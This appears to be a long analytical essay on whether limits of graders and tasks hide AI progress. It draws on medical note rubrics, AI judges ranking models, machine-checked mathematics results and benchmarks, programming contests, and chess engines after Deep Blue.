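Half of the rubrics had five criteria or fewer, and a quarter of the later notes scored 100%. A rubric can't rank two notes that both meet all its criteria, even if the clinician who wrote it would see at once which was better. The clinicians hadn't become less consistent, because they wrote their rubrics once and didn't rank the later notes. This grader ceiling comes from the rubrics, so a clinician could raise it by writing more demanding criteria.

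It's less clear that more demanding criteria would measure anything useful. Some of the clinicians had trouble separating the best notes from the worst, and one described "a distinction without meaningful difference". Once a note is complete and accurate, there may be little left to improve. If so, note-taking has reached a task ceiling, and the flat scores hide very little progress.

The study also included AI-written rubrics, and their agreement with the clinicians' rubrics didn't fall. Tau was 0.34 to 0.44 for the early versions and 0.42 to 0.46 for the later ones. Shah and colleagues think the AI-written rubrics improved, but OpenAI's o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics seem to have stayed the same while the notes changed.

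The way the researchers selected the clinicians' rubrics may explain part of the difference. They kept a clinician's rubric only if it reliably separated the notes that clinician had picked as best and worst, but they didn't apply this rule to the AI-written rubrics. The clinicians' rubrics may therefore have suited the notes used to select them better than later notes. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employs some of the researchers.

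### Ranking models that all got the answer right

A pass or fail grade discards most of the information in a system's answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from the AI safety research programme LASR Labs and several partners, tested whether judges could recover some of it. The judges were AI models that saw only the tested models' correct solutions to easy problems. They had to predict from these how well each tested model would do on harder problems that the judges never saw.

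The researchers did this with past models, for which they already knew the results on the hard problems. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used one group as references to predict the abilities of the next. If the three strongest reference models all solved a problem, it counted as easy. The researchers measured each model's true capability on the remaining problems, using a statistical model that places capability and difficulty on one scale:

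$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c - d)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a model of capability $c$ solves a problem of difficulty $d$, and $a$ sets how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Multiple-choice questions also need an allowance for guessing. If $a$ is 1, a model solves half of the problems whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% of those one unit easier and 27% of those one unit harder. On the study's scale for maths, a 2023 version of GPT-4 is at about −1.9 and the study's best model from late 2025 is at 1.6.

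The most successful method was to show a judge two correct solutions to the same problem and ask which came from the more capable model. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so that it couldn't gain by favouring whichever came first. The researchers first ran this on pairs of reference models to find out how the judge's preferences related to known differences in capability. Then they compared each new model with the references:

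$$\text{estimate} = c_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\left(\frac{w+1}{n-w+1}\right)$$

The new model wins $w$ of $n$ comparisons with a reference model of capability $c_{\text{ref}}$, and $k$ is the judge's sensitivity. If it wins 30 of 40 comparisons and $k$ is 0.8, the logarithm is 1.04 and the new model's estimated capability is 1.3 units above the reference model's. The study combines the estimates from all the reference models and gives the more reliable ones more weight.

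The table shows the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The first column uses only the easy problems' scores. Every solution in the experiment is correct, so those scores can't separate the models, and the estimate for each new model is the average capability of the references.

| Field | Scores alone | Judge rates each solution from 1 to 10 | Judge compares pairs |
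|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The improvement was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in maths or science. The forecasts in the first column are also easy to beat, because they assume that new models are no better on average than those of six months before. A forecaster who expected the usual progress would have done better, though the study gives no figure for this.

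This result counts against the claim that graders can't rank systems above their own level. The judges came from the older group, so many of the models they ranked were stronger than the judges themselves. Yet pairwise judging didn't become less accurate as the new models' lead over the best reference grew. The task was easier than most grading, though, because both solutions were known to be correct and the judges didn't have to look for mistakes.

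The judges may also have relied on style. In one example, two models correctly answered a quantum mechanics question, and the judge preferred the longer solution because it included a derivation. The judge correctly identified the stronger model but missed a false statement in the solution it preferred. In a few settings, adding problems made the predictions worse, which suggests that the judges had consistent biases that further comparisons reinforced. Sceptics would distrust such a judge because developers could train a model to write impressive derivations without making it more capable.

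The method failed badly on the reasoning models that arrived in early 2025, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In maths, judges from late 2024 placed five of these models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. If $a$ is 1, an error of that size means predicting that a model will solve only 5% to 11% of problems that it actually solves half the time. For three ordinary models from the same months, the typical error was about half a unit.

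The unfamiliar reasoning text doesn't fully explain the failure. When the researchers removed it, the squared error for the five models fell from 6.2 to 3.4. That drop could be due to chance, and the error was still far higher than for the ordinary models. The judges had learned how 2024 models' solutions reflected their capability, and that relationship no longer held for the new kind of model.

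Across all eight maths models of early 2025, the pairwise estimates had a larger squared error than assuming no progress, 3.97 against 3.41. A forecaster who relied on them would have missed a jump in capability as it happened, and forecasts of later milestones would probably have been late. When the researchers used reasoning models as judges for the next half-year, the error in maths fell to 0.27, so newer judges seem to have fixed most of the problem. But in early 2026 the error rose to 0.57, slightly worse than assuming no progress, although no comparable new kind of model had appeared.

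## What proof checking has revealed in mathematics

The physicists who re-marked AI answers had to work out the right answers themselves first. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do much of that work. It can confirm a proof that no expert has understood, so an AI system can get full credit for correct work no matter how much better than the experts it is. If the limits of human graders have been hiding superhuman progress, that progress should be easier to see in mathematics than in most fields. Mathematics is also a test of the sceptics' claim that gains tend to disappear when checked, because companies have often announced results before outsiders checked them.

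### What a checker can confirm

Lean checks unfamiliar proofs by the same rules as familiar ones, and it rejects wrong proofs no matter how many attempts are made. A company can therefore make thousands of attempts at a theorem and keep only the proofs that pass, without getting credit for wrong proofs that an inaccurate grader would accept.

A person still has to check the translation into Lean's language, where one wrong word can matter. The twin prime conjecture, for example, concerns pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, and says that they never run out:

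$$\text{for every } N \text{ there is a prime } p > N \text{ such that } p + 2 \text{ is also prime}$$

If the translator writes "some" instead of "every", the statement becomes trivial, because 3 and 5 are enough to prove it. The Lean file could also list the conjecture as an axiom, so a reader has to check the assumptions too.

Checking that a theorem has been translated correctly into Lean is far less work than reading its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the release names twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each, so a person checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

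A correct statement can also be narrower than people think. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force. In September, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that for some smooth force the flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. According to a post collected on Planet Musings, there were early rumours that OpenAI had solved the equations, which would have meant understanding turbulence. The theorem proves only that a suitable force exists, and it left open whether a fluid can blow up when $f$ is zero. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved in November that it can.

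Proof checkers cannot determine whether a theorem matters. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. It lowers the power of a logarithm in the running time from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, which would save less than one part in a trillion of the time for a list of a billion numbers. Aaronson still considers the results real progress because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them elsewhere.

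### Olympiad scores reach the top

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI system solved five of them, and three former medallists gave its proofs 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. According to Scientific American, the system worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without the internet or other tools. Of the 630 students, 26 did better, and five of them got full marks. A year later, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored all 42 points.

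The seven-point rise is a very poor measure of how much AI improved that year. The 2025 system had one problem left to solve, and any system that solves all six gets 42, whether it barely solves the hardest one or could also prove a famous conjecture. This is a task ceiling, because experts can follow a correct solution to a school contest problem and better graders would not have raised the maximum score.

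Even so, some mathematicians judged AI by its Olympiad results. In an interview with Epoch AI before the summer of 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto noted that practically every leading model had won gold and called this a good baseline for what to expect of AI. Litt also planned to discuss a few open problems that AI had helped to resolve, so the Olympiad wasn't the only evidence.

### Two theorems about prime numbers

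Open problems are a better measure because a system that improves can always go on to harder ones. One of the hardest, the Riemann hypothesis, concerns the zeta function, which governs how regularly the primes are spaced. The function's nontrivial zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that this real part is always 1/2.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page proof of a weaker statement:

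$$\zeta(s) \neq 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) > \tfrac{7}{8}$$

The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so the new theorem rules them out in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Mathematicians could previously exclude them only from a sliver that narrows to nothing. A strip without zeros limits how far the number of primes below $x$ can differ from the predicted number. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is $x^{7/8}$ under the theorem and $x^{1/2}$ under the full hypothesis. For $x = 10^{24}$, these limits are $10^{21}$ and $10^{12}$, compared with about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes in total.

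*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the theorem has a complete Lean proof and that someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so a mistranslation is unlikely. A reader can compare those nine lines with the intended theorem in minutes, whereas experts might take months to referee 199 pages.

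Experts also easily saw that the result was important. Tim Santens, a mathematician whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of it as science fiction. Another, Roman Sauer, recognised a trick from Sauer's own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. This counts against the idea that experts can't recognise work that is better than their own. They couldn't have produced these proofs, but they knew how important the problems were and could recognise at least some of the ideas.

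The full Riemann hypothesis took another 45 days. On November 20, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's internal Claude models. Alpöge and Claude also posted a Lean proof, which took less than 48 hours to check, according to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

### Counting solved problems

Famous theorems could be exceptions, so a count over a fixed list is more informative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. Fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year, and the most in any one year was four.

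Small errors in the list can't explain such a large jump, but the exact figure deserves some caution. Mentions measure fame more than difficulty, and AI companies have good reasons to spend most on famous problems. OpenAI's zeta result, for instance, didn't come from the standard procedure behind the rest of its October release. Problems can also overlap. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also proves the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker statement about the size of the zeta function, so a list with both would record two successes for one proof. A count of successes also doesn't show how many attempts failed.

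A different ranking gives a lower but still high share. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 of these 500 problems (18%) in the October release alone. Proof checking removes the need for an expert to judge correctness here, but the ranking relies on AI to judge which theorems matter.

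A problem can be partly solved. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with special cases solved. Counting those as solved would make progress look much faster.

Counterexamples are often easier to check than general proofs, but they make up a minority of the AI results in two collections. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they account for a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share is 21% (78 of 372).

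### The Erdős problems

Much of the earlier excitement about AI and open problems came from a less reliable list. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that records which are open. Some of Erdős's statements were ambiguous, so Bloom had to decide what they most sensibly meant. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years before the site recorded the change.

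In October 2025, GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. Finding the papers was useful, but OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. He deleted the post after Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

Google DeepMind tested the same list more systematically that December. Its research agent Aletheia, built on Gemini, attempted 700 problems marked open, and an AI verifier cut the results to 212 candidates for human experts to read. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) reports that of the 200 candidates the experts could grade clearly, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the problem Erdős had meant, and eight of those 13 problems already had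 solutions in the literature, which left five apparently new solutions.

A proof checker would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs, but it would have accepted the 50 correct answers to misread questions if whoever wrote the formal statements had misread the questions in the same way.

The high failure rate doesn't mean that the AI verifier was useless. The share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on both the system and the filter:

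$$\text{share correct} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Here $p$ is the share of problems for which the system produces a correct proof, and $f$ is the share of its failures that pass the filter. Aletheia produced 63 correct proofs for 700 problems, so $p$ is about 9%, and 137 of the 637 failures passed the filter, so $f$ is about 21.5%. (This ignores the ungraded candidates and any correct proofs that the verifier rejected.) The formula then gives 32%, which matches what the experts found. If a later system could prove half of the problems, the same filter would give 82%. Unchecked claims can therefore become more trustworthy even if checking doesn't improve, because the systems fail less often.

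In May 2026, AI solved a well-known Erdős problem. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, recounts that Bloom put the problem on a list of ten favourite Erdős problems on April 16, partly to show that not all of them were neglected puzzles. On May 20, OpenAI announced a counterexample from an internal model, which the model couldn't have found by searching the literature. The counterexample gives arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$, which for large enough $n$ is more than the conjecture allows.

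### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's August release covered ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the system that produced the ten proofs nearly always succeeds or rarely does.

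For its October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, a little over 9% of the problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing power at $100 to $1,000.

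OpenAI classifies 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. About 156 of the 372 (42%) came with complete Lean proofs, but when Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might have issues (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

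Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that two others depended on the same construction. By October 10, another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the true error rate is probably higher, because mathematicians could have read only a small part of the collection in four days. The withdrawals also show how errors spread when new results depend on one another. OpenAI's proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers is a more important example of such dependence. The problem asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can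 do this depends on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the full proof is right would be about 86%.

Lean removes this weakness only when the formal proof includes everything the theorem depends on. If the proof assumes a result from another paper, Lean verifies the remaining steps but not that result.

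### First Proof

OpenAI chose which results to publish. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids that selection by fixing the problems in advance and, since June 2026, running the AI systems itself. The problems come from mathematicians' own research. Each has a human proof that has never appeared online, so a system can't find the answer by searching the way GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems.

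The February batch was a trial without official marking. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions for anyone to attempt, then released their own proofs about a week later. In their earlier tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think struggled with many of the questions when given a single attempt. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said it had run an internal model on all ten and warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its proofs were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

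*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) turned the trial into a proper test. Four systems had up to 24 hours and no human help. About 30 specialists then refereed 39 solutions much as they would journal papers, without knowing which system had written them. At least two specialists read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems got a passing solution from at least one system.

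The specialists noticed both good and bad work that a simpler grader might have missed. One system impressed its reviewers by solving a problem about random processes with a new method that differed from the human solution. But systems often wrote out the routine steps in detail and gave little support for the hardest one, only an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Sceptics worry about such proofs because a hasty reader would probably accept them.

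| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of human proofs | about 5 pages or less | up to 8 pages | up to 12 pages |
| Systems tested | open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Expert reviewers | no formal marking | about 30 | 30 |
| Problems solved by the best system | no official result | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Problems solved by OpenAI's model on its own | no official result | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
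| Problems solved by at least one system | no official result | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The best system in both June and October was ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that calls several companies' models many times and checks their work. First Proof (2026) reports that the cost of running ProofCouncil on the ten problems fell from $3,200 to $1,888, while the cost of running OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36. The cost per solved problem fell from about $457 to $210 for ProofCouncil and from $23 to $5 for OpenAI's model.

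With only ten problems per batch, ProofCouncil's rise from seven to nine could be luck, because a system that solves 70% of such problems on average would get at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. The problems also changed between batches. But both returning entrants improved by two, and there is no obvious sign that the October batch was easier, since the permitted length of the human proofs went up from 8 pages to 12.

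The third batch also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs. If a right proof earns one point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, a system with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when:

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one earns ($c = 1$), a system should leave a problem blank unless its proof is more likely right than wrong. Without a penalty, it should always submit something, and reviewers must identify the bad proofs. A chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

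The penalty didn't stop every system from submitting wrong proofs. Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, spent about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. First Proof's reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

Even the strong systems' correct proofs weren't always good papers. Only four of the ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model in October, had adequate citations. Seven of ProofCouncil's did, but a third of its solutions got negative average marks for their writing. A proof checker like Lean can't detect either fault.

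### Did capped scores hide the jump?

Olympiad scores could not show most of the progress, because the maximum is 42 and AI systems had reached 35 by July 2025. First Proof was much harder, but its June 2026 results gave little sign of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published four months later. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* called the systems useful but deeply flawed assistants, and Nature reported that they fell short of top mathematicians.

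The June reviewers don't seem to have underrated the systems. They accepted a proof that used a method new to them and rejected others for specific gaps. No system made substantial progress on one of the problems, in metric geometry, and stricter or more lenient grading could hardly have changed that.

Which systems were tested matters more. First Proof accepted only publicly available models, whereas the unit distance counterexample, the August proofs and the October manuscripts all came from internal OpenAI models. Someone with access to those models could have used the same graders to see the jump earlier.

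Limited computing budgets also hid some ability. While choosing the June problems, First Proof's editors let the people who wrote them test them on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten. About a month later, systems that could call public models repeatedly for up to 24 hours solved seven. A forecaster who had seen only the 30-minute tests would have concluded that AI could solve none of these problems, when it could solve most of them.

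A test without human graders or easy tasks gave no earlier warning. One of the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Finding one is very hard, but a computer can check a candidate almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. After OpenAI's August release, a commenter on Understanding AI said that 3 of the 50 problems had been solved, mostly the less interesting ones. If weak graders had been hiding the jump, this score should have risen well before the others, but it was still low.

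Some progress before 2026 may still have been hidden. Few people ran expensive attempts on hard open problems, so a system that could have solved some of them might never have been tried on them. To detect it, forecasters would have needed more tasks, bigger budgets and access to unreleased models far more than better judges of proofs. Whether they expected such results earlier or later than they came is a separate question.

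### How often unchecked claims survived

The early cases support the sceptics, but the later ones are much less favourable to them. The cases aren't strictly comparable, since some are public announcements and others are attempts that experts graded before they attracted much attention.

| Date | Claims or attempts | Result after checking |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10 Erdős solutions that OpenAI's Weil announced as new | none was new |
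| December 2025 | 200 gradable Aletheia candidates | 63 correct, 13 of them for the intended problem |
| February 2026 | 10 First Proof attempts by an internal OpenAI model | at least 5 right, by OpenAI's account |
| June 2026 | 10 First Proof problems, best system | 7 right |
| October 2026 | 10 First Proof problems, best system | 9 right |
| October 2026 | 10 First Proof problems, open-weight system | none right |
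| October 2026 | 722 OpenAI manuscripts, after four days | 3 withdrawn, 14 repaired |

For the strongest systems, the share of correct proofs has risen from about a third to nine in ten within a year. Part of that rise comes from easier problems, because First Proof uses problems with short known solutions, while Aletheia attempted problems that nobody was known to have solved. The share also varied across systems, from zero to nine in ten in the same week of October. Any general rule about whether unchecked gains are real would have been badly wrong for one of those systems.

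The October manuscripts without a complete Lean proof, which cover about 216 results, are the largest remaining test. GPT-6 Astra failed on three of its ten First Proof problems that month, and at that rate about 65 of the 216 results would be wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI used an internal model and published results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried. But finding only a few errors in the first four days doesn't rule out such a high error rate, and how soon we know will depend on how quickly mathematicians or Lean can check the rest.

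## What programming contests and games show

Nobody has to read the code in a programming contest, whereas First Proof's reviewers had to read every proof. The organisers prepare hidden tests, run each contestant's program on them, and give credit if the output is right and the program stays within limits on time and memory. The style of the code doesn't affect the score, and neither does whether the organisers have seen the method before. A system can therefore beat every human contestant and still get full credit, so these contests shouldn't have a grader ceiling at the human level, although they can't measure further progress once a system solves every problem.

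### How contests award points

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a team solves a problem only if its program passes every hidden test. If two teams solve the same number of problems, the one with less penalty time wins. Penalty time is the total time a team took to reach each solution, plus 20 minutes for each wrong submission before it.

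The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, gives partial credit. Each of its six problems is worth 100 points and has easier versions with smaller inputs, so a correct but slow program still earns some points.

Grading a contest problem requires knowing the right outputs. Problem setters usually get them from their own solution, which they check on small cases against a program that tries every possibility. They therefore can't use a problem they can't solve, but they have months to solve it, while contestants have hours. This lets contests measure performance well above the best contestant's, though not without limit.

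### Full marks

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have put it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

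A system that could have solved 30 such problems would also have scored 12. But GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and OpenAI solved the last one only with an experimental model, after eight failed attempts. That problem was probably close to the limit of what OpenAI's models could do, so the task ceiling hid little of their ability at the time.

The contest's ceiling would probably hide much more now, but there is no newer contest result. ICPC has scheduled the next World Finals, still named "2026", for April 2027 in Dubai. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems from an open model with only 30 billion parameters. Solving nine problems was enough to match the fourth-placed team, which won gold, so "gold medal" describes both this small model and a system that solved every problem.

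AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo each year. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, or 8,300 in total. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system scored all 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved the third or fifth problem.

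The system again got a perfect score, but the harder problems made the result more informative. On earlier contests, it had typically solved everything in under an hour. This time the fourth problem took about three hours and the fifth took longer. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's systems couldn't have solved most of these problems. Anyone who tested only on old finals would have missed much of that improvement, because the scores would have been at or near the maximum.

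Manheim argues that perfect scores can't separate human from strongly superhuman performance, since in many cases both humans and AI get everything right. In both of these finals, though, AI outscored the humans, and the maximum score hid only the size of its lead.

The 2026 IOI left more room above the best human score. A system that Ficek and colleagues built at Nvidia scored 535.4 points out of 600 during the contest. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. The system's run was unofficial, and the organisers didn't supervise it. It kept to the contestants' time limit, the ban on internet access and the limit of 50 submissions per problem, but it used up to 760 high-end Nvidia chips. In five later runs with a more general method, the score ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one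 run scored just below Xu.

Much of the score came from repeated attempts. The system submitted ten programs per problem and used their scores to write the next ten. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version averaged 304 points with a single attempt, 344 after the first round of ten submissions, and 502 after the fifth. Extra attempts added nearly 200 points without any change to the model. A forecaster who compares scores from different years therefore needs to know how many attempts and how much computing power each system had.

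### Scores without a maximum

AtCoder also holds "heuristic" contests, in which everyone works on one problem that is too large to solve perfectly. One task in *ALE-Bench*, a collection of 40 such contests, gives the program a large set of pickups and deliveries on a map. The program has to choose some of them and plan a route that makes each chosen pickup before its delivery. The score is the route's length, and shorter is better. The grader only has to check that the route follows the rules and add up its length, so the problem can be scored without knowing the best answer, unlike an ordinary contest problem.

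In the 2025 final, OpenAI's system led for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The system finished second, ahead of the other human finalists.

The organisers of the two-day 2026 final chose a problem that they expected to suit humans, but OpenAI's system won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Psyho's guess that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The final ranking uses inputs that contestants haven't been scored on before, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, so tuning a program to the visible tests can't explain the win.

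An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came 21st among more than 1,000 people in an ordinary heuristic contest in May 2025, according to the company's paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Sakana AI reports that the agent finished first against 804 people in a later contest, using about $1,300 of computing.

These scores are hard to extrapolate because each contest has a new problem with its own units, so subtracting the 2025 score from the 2026 score doesn't give a year's progress. Psyho's guess suggests a better unit, how much longer people would need to reach the same result. That resembles METR's time horizon, but here it rests on one expert's estimate, and Psyho stressed that the number was hard to predict.

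The task itself can also impose a limit. Suppose the shortest possible route is 100 kilometres, the best human finds one of 104 and an AI system finds one of 101. No later system can improve on that by more than one kilometre. Progress on the task would level off above the human level even though the grader measured every route correctly.

### What a rating means above nearly all human players

Ratings avoid the problem of changing units, because they depend on who beats whom. Codeforces, a website that runs frequent programming contests, rates its users by a method similar to the Elo system in chess. The chance that one player finishes ahead of another depends on the difference in their ratings:

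$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the first player's lead in rating points. A player with a 400-point lead should finish ahead ten times out of eleven.

A rating has no maximum, but measuring it accurately requires opponents of similar strength. Suppose the best human in each contest is rated 3,700 and an AI system finishes first 20 times out of 20. A system rated 317 points above the best human would do that only 5% of the time, so the AI system is probably above 4,000. But systems rated 4,700 and 6,000 would both be likely to win all 20. The rating is therefore a censored score once the system stops losing to humans. Adding more human opponents would help only if some of them could beat it.

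*冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 网易, compares AI with top-rated human programmers on a single problem. In a Codeforces contest on November 21, 2026, the only one of 519 contestants to solve it was the winner, Kevin114514, whose rating before the contest was 3,659. Ten others submitted programs that failed. When the article's testers gave the problem to AI models five days later, GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5.

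Kevin114514 finished an easier version of the problem in the 70th minute and the hard version in the 109th, so the hard version took 39 minutes. That is the right figure to compare with the model's time, because the contest had seven problems and the 109 minutes included work on others. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hard version about three times as fast, without having done the easier one first.

The grading was also weaker than in the contest. The testers didn't submit the two AI programs to Codeforces. The problem involved a game in which players knock out each other's pieces, and the testers checked the programs against a slow program that could handle only games with at most four pieces a side. For large games, they could check only that the two AI programs gave the same answers. Both programs relied on the same rule, so if that rule failed only in large games, both would have given the same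 wrong answers.

### Chess engines after Deep Blue

Chess has a much longer record of machines at and above the human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Manheim says that engines then took about a decade to become far better than the best grandmasters. The main matches of the period allow a rough check. If an engine wins a share $s$ of the points, its implied rating lead is:

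$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

| Year | Engine and opponent | Engine's points | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov | 3.5 of 6 | 58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior, Kasparov | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz, Kasparov | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra, Michael Adams | 5.5 of 6 | 417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | 4 of 6 | 120 |

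Each match was short, so the individual leads are very uncertain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were level before their last game, and one different result would have turned the engine's win into a tie or a loss. Across the three matches of 2002 and 2003, the engines scored 9 of the 18 points. Adams was a top-ten player but not the world's best, whereas Kramnik was world champion when he lost clearly in 2006. Given these results, Manheim's figure of a decade looks about right.

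Chess programs kept improving between 1997 and 2003, even though their results against humans stayed flat. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with chips made for chess, whereas its successors in these matches reached its level on much more ordinary machines. The results stayed flat partly because of this change in hardware, which had nothing to do with the grader or a lack of harder opponents.

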